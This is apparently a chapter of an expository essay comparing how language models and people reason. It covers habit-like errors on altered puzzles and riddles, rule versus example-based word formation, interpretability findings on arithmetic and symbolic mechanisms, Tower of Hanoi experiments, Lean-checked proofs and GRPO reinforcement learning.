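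### Answers pulled towards familiar text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One of their tests was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure for decoding each letter is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 51% of messages right when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

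Some of the errors look very much like habits. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over a hundred times more common on the internet than ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

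OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 still showed this bias towards likely text, but less strongly. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens to do so, much as people in the Stroop task take longer to give the less familiar response even when they get it right.

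### A familiar puzzle made trivial

Both of those models are now out of date. More recent tests use well-known puzzles with the difficulty removed. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this to 97 puzzles, changing as few words as possible.

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the counts of the other two colours would both be zero. Those two counts would therefore have to start a multiple of three apart. The counts start 2, 2 and 4 apart, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

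The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can pair off exactly with the yellow ones, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. Seeing this takes no algebra. But o1 used the kind of argument that solves the original problem, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and answered yes without mentioning the pairing. The answer was correct but the reasoning was invalid, because failing to prove that something is impossible does not show that it is possible.

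Malek and colleagues tested whether the familiar wording was the cause by rewriting 64 of the easy versions in new settings. For example, the chameleons became supporters of three football clubs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models they compared on these 64.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
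| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine did better after the rewording, so the familiar text was part of the problem. The popcorn experiment found the same dependence on a cue. Language models did the rewording and people checked the results, but it may have made some puzzles clearer. OpenAI's o3 did no worse on the easy versions than on the originals here, though on all 97 puzzles its score fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

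People make this kind of mistake too. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people a series of problems about measuring water with three jars that all required the same long sequence of pourings. Most people kept using that sequence on later problems that had a much shorter solution. With jars holding 23, 49 and 3 units, for example, they measured out 20 by filling the second jar and pouring off 23, then 3 and 3 again, although 23 minus 3 is also 20. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

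The effect also appears in models answering medical questions. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on cases where subtle evidence contradicted a familiar diagnosis. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose the familiar diagnosis at a rate of 60.9%, although it was better than most at ordinary cases.

### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

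| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model could reproduce a riddle more closely, it was more likely to solve it but less likely to answer the altered version correctly. This is better evidence of habit-like error than the drop in accuracy alone, because it connects the error to how well the model had learned the original. It is also what one would expect from Shiffrin and Schneider's experiment with swapped letters.

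The comparison with people is less certain. None of the models used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, while people had unlimited time. Each person answered three original and three altered riddles, so they could notice that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each question on its own. "How is this possible?" is also an odd question about a man who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday, so suspecting a catch is reasonable. Still, people who read the same words looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their answers to the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

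### Sun's thesis that models have only intuition

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun would expect such errors, given his argument in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024). He draws on dual-process theory, which holds that people have both implicit and explicit mental processes. Implicit processes, such as intuition, work by association and similarity, pick up statistical patterns from repeated experience, and need no step-by-step control. Explicit processes are deliberate and effortful, and often follow rules. Sun argues that language models correspond to implicit processes and lack explicit ones, apart from a limited ability to handle symbols.

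Part of his evidence is that models and people share some intuitive errors. For example, both judge an argument's logic more accurately when its correct conclusion is also believable. The results with altered puzzles add to this evidence. But the riddles suggest that a model's intuitions can differ from a person's. Models tended to look for a trick even when there was none, whereas people tended to take a question literally even when it had one. Intuitions depend on experience, and the models had evidently been trained on many of these riddles and their solutions.

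The claim that models lack explicit processes is weaker. The studies Sun cites for it date from 2021 to 2024, and he treats the absence of step-by-step control as self-evident. The claim fairly describes a model that answers directly, but it is at least debatable for one that writes out and revises several pages of working. Sun says that larger models might "maybe eventually" manage full symbolic reasoning, but he would still add a separate symbolic system, which people could inspect more easily and which could monitor the model.

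One of Sun's arguments also counts against him. Critics say a model might show intuitive behaviour without having intuition. He replies that a system that shows a reasonably broad range of intuitive behaviour probably does have intuition. By the same standard, a model that shows a broad range of deliberate reasoning probably does reason deliberately. To deny this, Sun would need to explain why behaviour is enough to judge intuition but not reasoning.

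### Alexander's argument about levels

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who dismiss a model as "just a next-token predictor" confuse what shaped the system with what it does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, so people are predictors in much the same sense as models.

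His main example comes from research at Anthropic into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude must track how many characters the line already contains. It represents the count as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares it with the line's length by, in effect, rotating the helix. Although the task is next-token prediction, the model does it by a kind of measurement rather than by looking up which token usually follows the last one.

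Alexander is right that the training objective does not reveal the mechanism. One example of an intricate mechanism shows that some predictions rest on a real calculation, but it does not establish his further claim that a model's reasoning looks like "good, normal thinking". The theory that the brain learns mainly by prediction is also influential but not settled.

The training objective can still help explain a model's errors. McCoy and colleagues predicted from next-token training alone that GPT-4 would do worse when the answer was unlikely text, and it did. They use evolution as an analogy too, but to make the opposite point. Humans inherited a spine from four-legged ancestors, and people who walk upright get back pain. They therefore prefer to think of a model solving a mathematical problem as a text predictor that someone is using for mathematics. Alexander could accept this evidence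 without accepting their description, since he says each system's strengths and weaknesses come from what it was trained to predict. The training objective is therefore a reasonable guide to where a model is likely to make mistakes, though it does little to explain how the model reaches correct answers.

### Chain of thought as controlled processing

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing the next token. A chain of thought removes this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and then use it. To multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it can write out three steps that are each much more common than the whole calculation: 328 times 7 is 2,296, a fifth of this is 459.2, and adding 31 gives 490.2.

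This resembles controlled processing in that it is slow, goes one step at a time, and can deal with combinations the model has never practised. The text also serves as a kind of working memory, although it holds far more than a person can keep in mind. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes o1 as potentially adding System 2 to the fast pattern recognition of System 1. System 2 is the slow, deliberate kind of thinking in Daniel Kahneman's popular version of dual-process theory.

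Chain of thought seems to reduce habit-like errors. On the 97 puzzles that Malek and colleagues made easy, the four models trained to reason at length scored between 60% and 74%, while the other six scored between 18% and 49%. The reasoning models were also mostly newer, so some of the difference may have other causes.

A model also produces its chain of thought one token at a time, and a familiar pattern can take over there just as it can in a direct answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles. Prompting the models to reason in a more structured way improved their results, but the models still often gave the stock solution, sometimes with a stock justification that no longer fitted. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), reasoning models given a simplified card problem assumed a more complicated set-up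 with two cards and solved that instead. Writing out the steps gives a model a chance to notice that a question is unusual, but the model may still miss it. Holding back a practised response is a separate ability, and psychologists test it separately.

### Training away the written steps

With practice, people stop needing the steps they once recited. Researchers can produce a similar change in a model by having it solve problems with a chain of thought, then training it to give the same answers without one.

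In 2024 Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tested whether a language model could learn to skip the extra text that several methods use to improve its answers. With each method, the model answered the same questions many times, and the researchers kept the answers that came up in most attempts. They then fine-tuned the model to give those answers directly. This worked for methods such as rephrasing a question before answering it, but failed for step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems.

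Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber got further in the same year by removing the steps gradually. They first trained a model to write out its working in full. They then deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training examples and trained the model until it performed well without them, repeating this until only the answer remained. A small version of GPT-2 trained this way could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, but when trained only on questions and answers, it could not get beyond four-digit numbers.

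This is fairly similar to what Anderson called knowledge compilation, in which a learner driver stops having to recall each instruction. But the driver improves through practice alone, whereas a model in use can write out the same working repeatedly and get no quicker until someone collects the results and trains it on them.

Developers now often train small models on the written reasoning of larger ones, a method also called distillation. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with reasoning written by its R1 model. The small model also learns to write out the steps, so the reasoning does not become automatic.

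### Which comes first

People and language models can appear to learn in opposite orders. A learner driver starts with explicit instructions and eventually changes gear without thinking. A language model first learns to respond at once, during pretraining, and learns to reason step by step in later training.

This holds for many skills that people learn from a teacher, but a child's first language is a large exception. Children speak grammatically for years before anyone teaches them what a verb is, and many adults can't state the rules they follow. The amnesic patients who learned to read mirror writing did not start from a lasting memory of instructions either. Sun's own model of the mind, Clarion, can extract explicit rules from skills it has picked up implicitly, and turn rules it has used often into implicit skills.

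Models don't fully fit the pattern either. Pretraining text includes textbooks and worked solutions, so a model learns to write out procedures while it learns everything else. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, models then went from writing explicit steps to answering directly, which is supposedly the order in which people learn.

A more reliable difference is in how a rule becomes automatic. A person who is told a rule can apply it straight away, and with practice it gradually becomes automatic. A model can also apply a rule from its prompt straight away, but the rule becomes automatic only with further training, however often the model applies it.

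## Explicit rules, stored examples and heuristics

The claim that language models do not reason by explicit rules could mean that their answers don't fit a rule, that they don't contain one, or that they can't carry out a rule they are given. These are separate claims, because a falling stone fits the law of gravity without containing it, and a cookbook contains rules it can't carry out. A child who has learned column addition gives answers that fit the rule, can state it, and can apply it to numbers she has never added before.

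### Making nouns from invented adjectives

English turns many adjectives into nouns by adding "-ness" or "-ity". Adjectives in "-ish" nearly always take "-ness", as in "selfishness", and those in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability". Other endings are less consistent. For example, "sensitive" becomes "sensitivity", but "manipulative" more often becomes "manipulativeness".

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, tested how GPT-J, an open model from 2021, makes this choice for words absent from its training data. Because that data is public, they could fit two simpler models of human word formation to the words in it. One derives rules, such as "add -ity after -tive", and weights them by how reliable they are. The other compares a new word with stored examples and follows the most similar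 ones, without using rules. Each model had two versions, one counting each distinct word once and the other counting every occurrence.

The researchers then invented 200 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and recorded which noun GPT-J assigned a higher probability. The table gives the percentage of words for which each simpler model chose the same noun as GPT-J.

| Ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Examples, each word once | Examples, every occurrence |
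|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The regular endings cannot distinguish rules from stored examples, because both predict the same nouns. For the variable endings, a model based on stored examples matched GPT-J best when it counted every occurrence of a word. For "pepulative", the rule predicts "pepulativity", but GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", probably because the similar word "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in its training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The advantage over the better set of rules is small, and for "-ive" it is not statistically reliable.

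A test on real words gives better evidence. If a rule produces "selfishness", the model's preference for that noun shouldn't depend on how often it appeared in the training text. But for all ten endings tested, GPT-J preferred the correct noun more strongly if it had appeared over a hundred times than if it had appeared ten times or fewer. This shows that GPT-J doesn't rely on a rule alone. Hofmann and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it doesn't handle any of these endings by rule, since a model that combined a rule with memories of particular words would also favour the common ones.

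People don't seem to follow a rule here either. When 22 native English speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives, the model with stored examples again fitted best, but in the version that counts each word once. It agreed with their majority choice on 76% of the "-ive" words and 64% of the "-ous" words. GPT-J agreed with them on 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 on only 44% and 40%. People apparently generalise over the words they know, regardless of how often they have heard each one. Janet Pierrehumbert, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* that the lack of this abstraction in language models is probably one reason they need so much more text than people. The study did not test that, and both of its language models are now old.

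### Working out a rule from examples

Other tasks require the learner to discover a rule. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 from a hidden set and judges which other numbers belong to it. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and compared its answers with existing data from people.

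They analysed both with a Bayesian model, which gives every possible set a prior probability and then favours small sets that fit the examples. Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. The chance of drawing 2 and then 8 at random is 1 in 36 from the six powers of two between 2 and 64, and 1 in 2,500 from the fifty even numbers. The examples therefore favour powers of two by about 69 to 1.

The Bayesian model has a setting for how much prior weight goes to mathematical rules, as opposed to ranges such as 20 to 30. The best fit was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, so by this measure the language model relied on rules more than people did. But the Bayesian model fitted o1-mini's answers much less well than people's, which makes the estimate for o1-mini less trustworthy. A version with no prior probabilities, which picks the set that makes the examples most likely, fitted o1-mini better.

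That version also explains o1-mini's oddest behaviour, which was to accept little except 15 when 15 was the only example. The set containing only 15 is the smallest that fits. People given the same example accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of five. Three other models, including GPT-4o, showed less systematic patterns.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) examines how people and LLMs learn logical rules. The learner sees sets of shapes, guesses which ones are "wudsy", and finds out after each set which guesses were right. The hidden rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". Before this paper, the best account of how people learn such rules came from Bayesian programs with built-in logical operators, such as "and", "or" and "not", which search for combinations that fit.

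Language models have no such operators built in, yet in four experiments they matched human learning at least as well as these programs did. The models also seemed to infer different kinds of rules than the programs did, so Loo and colleagues doubt that they had reinvented the same operators. The results make it hard to argue that a network trained on text cannot learn logical rules from examples, but they do not establish what form a rule takes inside the network or inside a person.

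### A new verb in the passive

Learners can often use meaning to extend a pattern to new cases. Someone who learns that a "wug" is a kind of bird can use the word wherever "bird" would fit. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) tried to remove this help. They taught people and models the invented verb "blorked" only in active sentences, such as "The … has always blorked the …", and taught them which nouns could fill each blank. They then tested whether learners put the nouns in the right places in passive sentences, such as "The … has always been blorked by the …".

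In one experiment, white things blorked red things, which fits no English verb. In another, buildings blorked vehicles, a little like the verb "shelter". People were as accurate in the passive as in the active, and those who had thought of a meaning for the verb did no better than the rest. Every model was less accurate in the passive. In a third experiment, which only the models took, humans blorked drinks. That fits common verbs such as "sip", and some models did at least as well in the passive as in the active.

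These people appear to have used a rule about sentence form, whereas the models needed the new verb to resemble a familiar one. But the largest model had only 2.8 billion weights, and all the models learned the verb by fine-tuning. As with the reversal curse, a large current model might well pass this test if the sentences were in its prompt instead. The human results also cover only good learners, since the researchers excluded 38 of the 118 participants, mostly for not learning the active sentences well enough.

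### How a model adds two numbers

A model's answers alone rarely show whether it contains a rule, so researchers have examined its internal computations. Arithmetic suits this work because it has well-known rules that work for all numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token. The models had to answer without writing out any working.

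To find the parts that matter, they ran the model on one sum, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different sum, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed, the component was important. For 226 − 68, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the prompt.
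2. In the middle and later layers, individual neurons in the feed-forward part respond to patterns in the numbers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when, for example, the first number is even.
3. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. Others pass information on to later layers.
4. The answer 158 fits many of the patterns at once, so its score ends up highest.

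Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5%) were enough to produce most of the correct answers. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on sums that fitted that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. No single type was essential, because several others supported the same answer.

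The model's errors also differ from those of a child who forgets to carry. The sums it got wrong matched more of its heuristics, on average, than the sums it got right, but the neurons behind those heuristics gave the correct answer too little support in total. In versions of another model, Pythia, saved during training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of a different method before them.

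Column addition needs separate digits, and these models receive whole numbers, so the result may not hold for models that read one digit at a time. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer only on six-digit addition. It became accurate, and they worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied the parts that carried out these algorithms into a larger model, which reused them when it learned subtraction. A transformer can therefore learn an algorithm for addition, even if one trained on ordinary text learns something else.

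### Rough size and last digit

The heuristics may be more organised than the word "bag" suggests. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly compute properties such as whether it is odd or even.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer and another works out its last digit. The second path uses something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the first path has narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. The same table entry was active when the model worked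 out the year of a journal volume by adding the volume number to the founding year, so the model can use the entry without seeing a written sum.

This method is hard to classify. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they are always right as long as the estimate stays within a range of ten numbers. The method is therefore a procedure, though not one that schools teach. It works for larger numbers only if the estimate remains accurate, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length. Current models often avoid this limitation by writing out the steps or running a program.

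Adults seem to use similar shortcuts. In experiments where people judge whether a sum is correct, they reject a wrong answer faster if it is far from the right one, or if it is odd when it should be even. Both effects would be less clear if people always added column by column and then compared the results.

### Mistaken explanations of one's own method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how textbooks explain addition, but the researchers had seen the model use a different method. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add by getting sums right, and nothing in pretraining requires its explanation to match its method.

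People also make this mistake. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nearly all of them denied that position could have had any effect.

Arithmetic offers a closer parallel. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, where the answer is simply the first number. Most of the children used this shortcut before they could report it. They began answering too quickly to have done the sums, while still saying that they had added and subtracted.

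People more reliably describe steps they are consciously holding in mind, such as the carried 1 in a sum on paper. Similarly, the explanation a model gives after answering is weak evidence about what happened in its layers, but if it writes out each column of a sum before answering, a researcher can change one of the digits to see whether the answer changes.

### Symbols inside a network

A rule such as "the third item repeats the first" applies to any items. To follow it, a learner needs a placeholder that can stand for anything, like a variable in algebra. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of syllables with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", for two minutes. The infants then listened longer to new syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", so they had learned the pattern and not just the sounds. Marcus argued that learning such patterns requires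 symbols, which the neural networks of the time lacked.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such symbols in Llama 3 70B, using patterns of the same kind. Suppose the prompt contains several examples that follow the pattern ABA, and then an unfinished one, "wo fe". The researchers identified three types of attention head that complete it in sequence:

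1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads convert each word into a variable, based on how it relates to the other words. "Wo" becomes A and "fe" becomes B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables. After A and B, they predict another A.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads look up which word A stands for in this example, and the model outputs "wo".

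This mechanism is close to what skeptics of neural networks said the networks lacked. It is quite different from the arithmetic heuristics because its middle step works on the variables, whatever words they stand for. One model family can evidently contain both kinds of mechanism, so the claims "models use heuristics" and "models use symbols" are both too general.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examines the origin of these mechanisms by training networks from scratch on a similar task. The variety of the training data mattered, but building a preference for symbols into the network's design did not. With a small vocabulary and few rules, networks first relied on simple statistics of the sequences and developed the symbolic mechanism only after much more training, as in grokking. A network can therefore use stored regularities before it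 develops something like a rule.

### Carrying out a known procedure

A model that hasn't learned a rule could still follow one given in its prompt. The best-known test of this is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127, 10 need 1,023 and 20 need 1,048,575.

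*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on this and other puzzles. The models did well with a few disks but failed almost completely beyond about eight. Putting the procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, made little difference. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles than on moderately hard ones. The researchers saw these results as a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

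One objection is that small errors add up. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish 7 disks 88% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time, and 15 disks almost never. In a later reply, the researchers tested whether random token choice caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of attempts at 8 disks and failed at 9 with random sampling, but failed completely at 8 disks without it. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one, and every extra move is another chance to do so.

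*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a different objection, arguing that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty because each Hanoi move takes almost no thought. In a preliminary test, several of the models nearly always wrote a correct program for solving 15 disks. This shows that they can state the procedure, which is in many programming textbooks. It doesn't refute the original finding that the models failed to carry out the steps themselves, because a computer runs the program.

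Running out of space does not fully explain that failure either. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had models solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, and they still struggled at around eight disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, was given the rules and seven disks. At move 23 it illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It went on making impossible moves and claimed at move 63 to have solved the puzzle, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. A person with real disks would have seen the mistake at once, but the model could track the disks only through its own text.

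In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab reported a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and made a fresh call for every move. Each call received the procedure and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

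Voting is very effective when errors are rare and independent. Suppose each call is right 99.9% of the time and, in the worst case, all wrong calls give the same answer. The chance that the wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is about (1/999)³, or one in a billion. Over the whole puzzle, the chance of any mistake is about 0.1%, whereas a mistake would be nearly certain if the system accepted the first answer at each step.

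So a model can apply a rule very reliably one step at a time. In the earlier tests, models failed to keep this up over hundreds of steps in one long text. In Meyerson's system, ordinary software kept the process going by passing the position from one step to the next and counting votes, and people had decided how to divide the task. A person solving the puzzle on paper also relies on a written record of the position, but she decides for herself to keep one.

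### Rules learned from training text

In these tests, the model can refer to the rule in its prompt at any time. A rule that appeared only in the training text is harder to follow, because a model can learn to predict a program's code without learning what the program does.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, found that a model can learn to run a program from its code alone if it also trains on worked examples of other programs. In one version of the training, the model first learns a set of invented functions from their code and examples of their output, then sees the code of new functions without examples. In the other version, it sees the code of all the functions first, then gets examples for only some of them. In both versions, the researchers test the model on functions for which it has seen only the code.

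Qwen3-14B learned a function about as well from seeing its code once as from training on 100 examples of what it does. The model could run the functions without a chain of thought, and it learned more from code than from the same instructions in English. Learning from code also reduced the kind of bias behind GPT-4's errors on unusual cipher shifts, because a cipher's code covers every shift equally.

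The model was still less reliable than when the instruction was in its prompt, and it had limited ability to combine two functions it had learned separately. A person who reads a recipe once may also get it wrong from memory. But this method narrows one gap between people and models, because a stated rule changed what the model could do even though the model saw no demonstration of it.

Simply repeating a general statement is less useful. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) trained a model with 68 million weights on stories that included invented facts, such as "pezzdens are fast". They then tested whether new details sensibly changed how likely the model rated such a statement. An irrelevant detail, such as colour, should make little difference, while a strong engine should make speed more likely.

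| Training text about the category | Irrelevant detail leaves the fact intact | Supporting detail strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement, repeated | 90% | 3% |
| Statements with conditions | 35% | 62% |

Mixing different kinds of statement gave the best overall score, but only narrowly. Larger open models showed a similar pattern, with mostly weak correlations. A model that has read "airplanes are fast" many times may therefore have learned that sentence more than a rule with conditions and exceptions.

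### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

To prove in Lean that the square of every even number is even, a user first writes the statement in Lean's notation. The user then writes an even number n as 2k for some whole number k, so n² is 4k², which is twice 2k² and therefore even. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the definitions, the axioms or something already proved, even if it looks like a step in a textbook.

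If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel is faulty. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they include no negative numbers, so a theorem about subtraction may differ from its ordinary reading. Reviewers also need to confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and contains no placeholders for missing steps, and Lean can list both.

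None of this shows how the model found the proof. It might have applied a known method systematically, adapted a proof of a similar theorem, or written thousands of attempts and kept the one that Lean accepted, and the finished file could be identical in each case. In the last case, Lean's kernel would have done much of the rule-following, just as ordinary software did part of the work in the million-move Hanoi solution. Mathematicians' published proofs don't show how they were found either, since many began as a hunch that the author only later justified.

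No general procedure exists for finding proofs, so the manuscripts are only indirect evidence on whether models carry out explicit rules. They do count against the idea that models can only repeat stored answers. If a result is new, the model cannot have copied it, and a long proof fails if any step is only approximately right. To learn whether the model followed rules while finding a proof, researchers would need its working and failed attempts as well as the proofs that passed.

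## Learning a skill by trial and feedback

When a program can check a model's answers, developers can train the model on the results. This form of reinforcement learning played a large part in producing o1, DeepSeek R1 and other models that reason at length. The feedback can be as limited as whether an answer is right. The proof checker Lean, for example, can check whether a proof is valid without showing how to find one. People often practise with equally little information, as when a basketball player sees whether a shot went in and adjusts the next one.

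### From a score to a change in the weights

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual scoring. An attempt at a mathematics problem scores 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. A piece of code scores 1 if it passes all its tests. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the attempts differ.
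2. The checking program scores each attempt.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely.

A widely used way to make the comparison is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. It gives each attempt a group-relative advantage:

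Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose a model makes four attempts and gets one right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

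| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | |

A rare success or failure changes the weights a good deal. If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when an attempt fails because of a slip after twenty sound steps, the sound steps are penalised too. But sound steps also appear in successful attempts, and over many attempts they are rewarded more than they are penalised. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that rewarding successes favours a step in proportion to p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the share of attempts that contain the step and Δ is how much more often those attempts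 succeed than attempts without it.

Suppose a useful step appears in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and 50 of those 100 succeed. Of the 900 attempts without it, only 45 succeed. The step appears in 10% of all attempts but 53% of the successful ones, so rewarding success makes the step more common even though nobody has identified it as useful. If the model never takes the step, training cannot reward it.

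### Deliberate practice

In 1993 the psychologists Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer distinguished deliberate practice from mere repetition, and from playing for pleasure or money. In deliberate practice, a teacher sets an exercise aimed at a particular weakness. The student works on it with full concentration, finds out at once what went wrong, and repeats the exercise with corrections. A violinist who keeps landing flat after moving her hand up the neck would play just the notes before and after the shift, slowly, until they are in tune, instead of starting the piece again.

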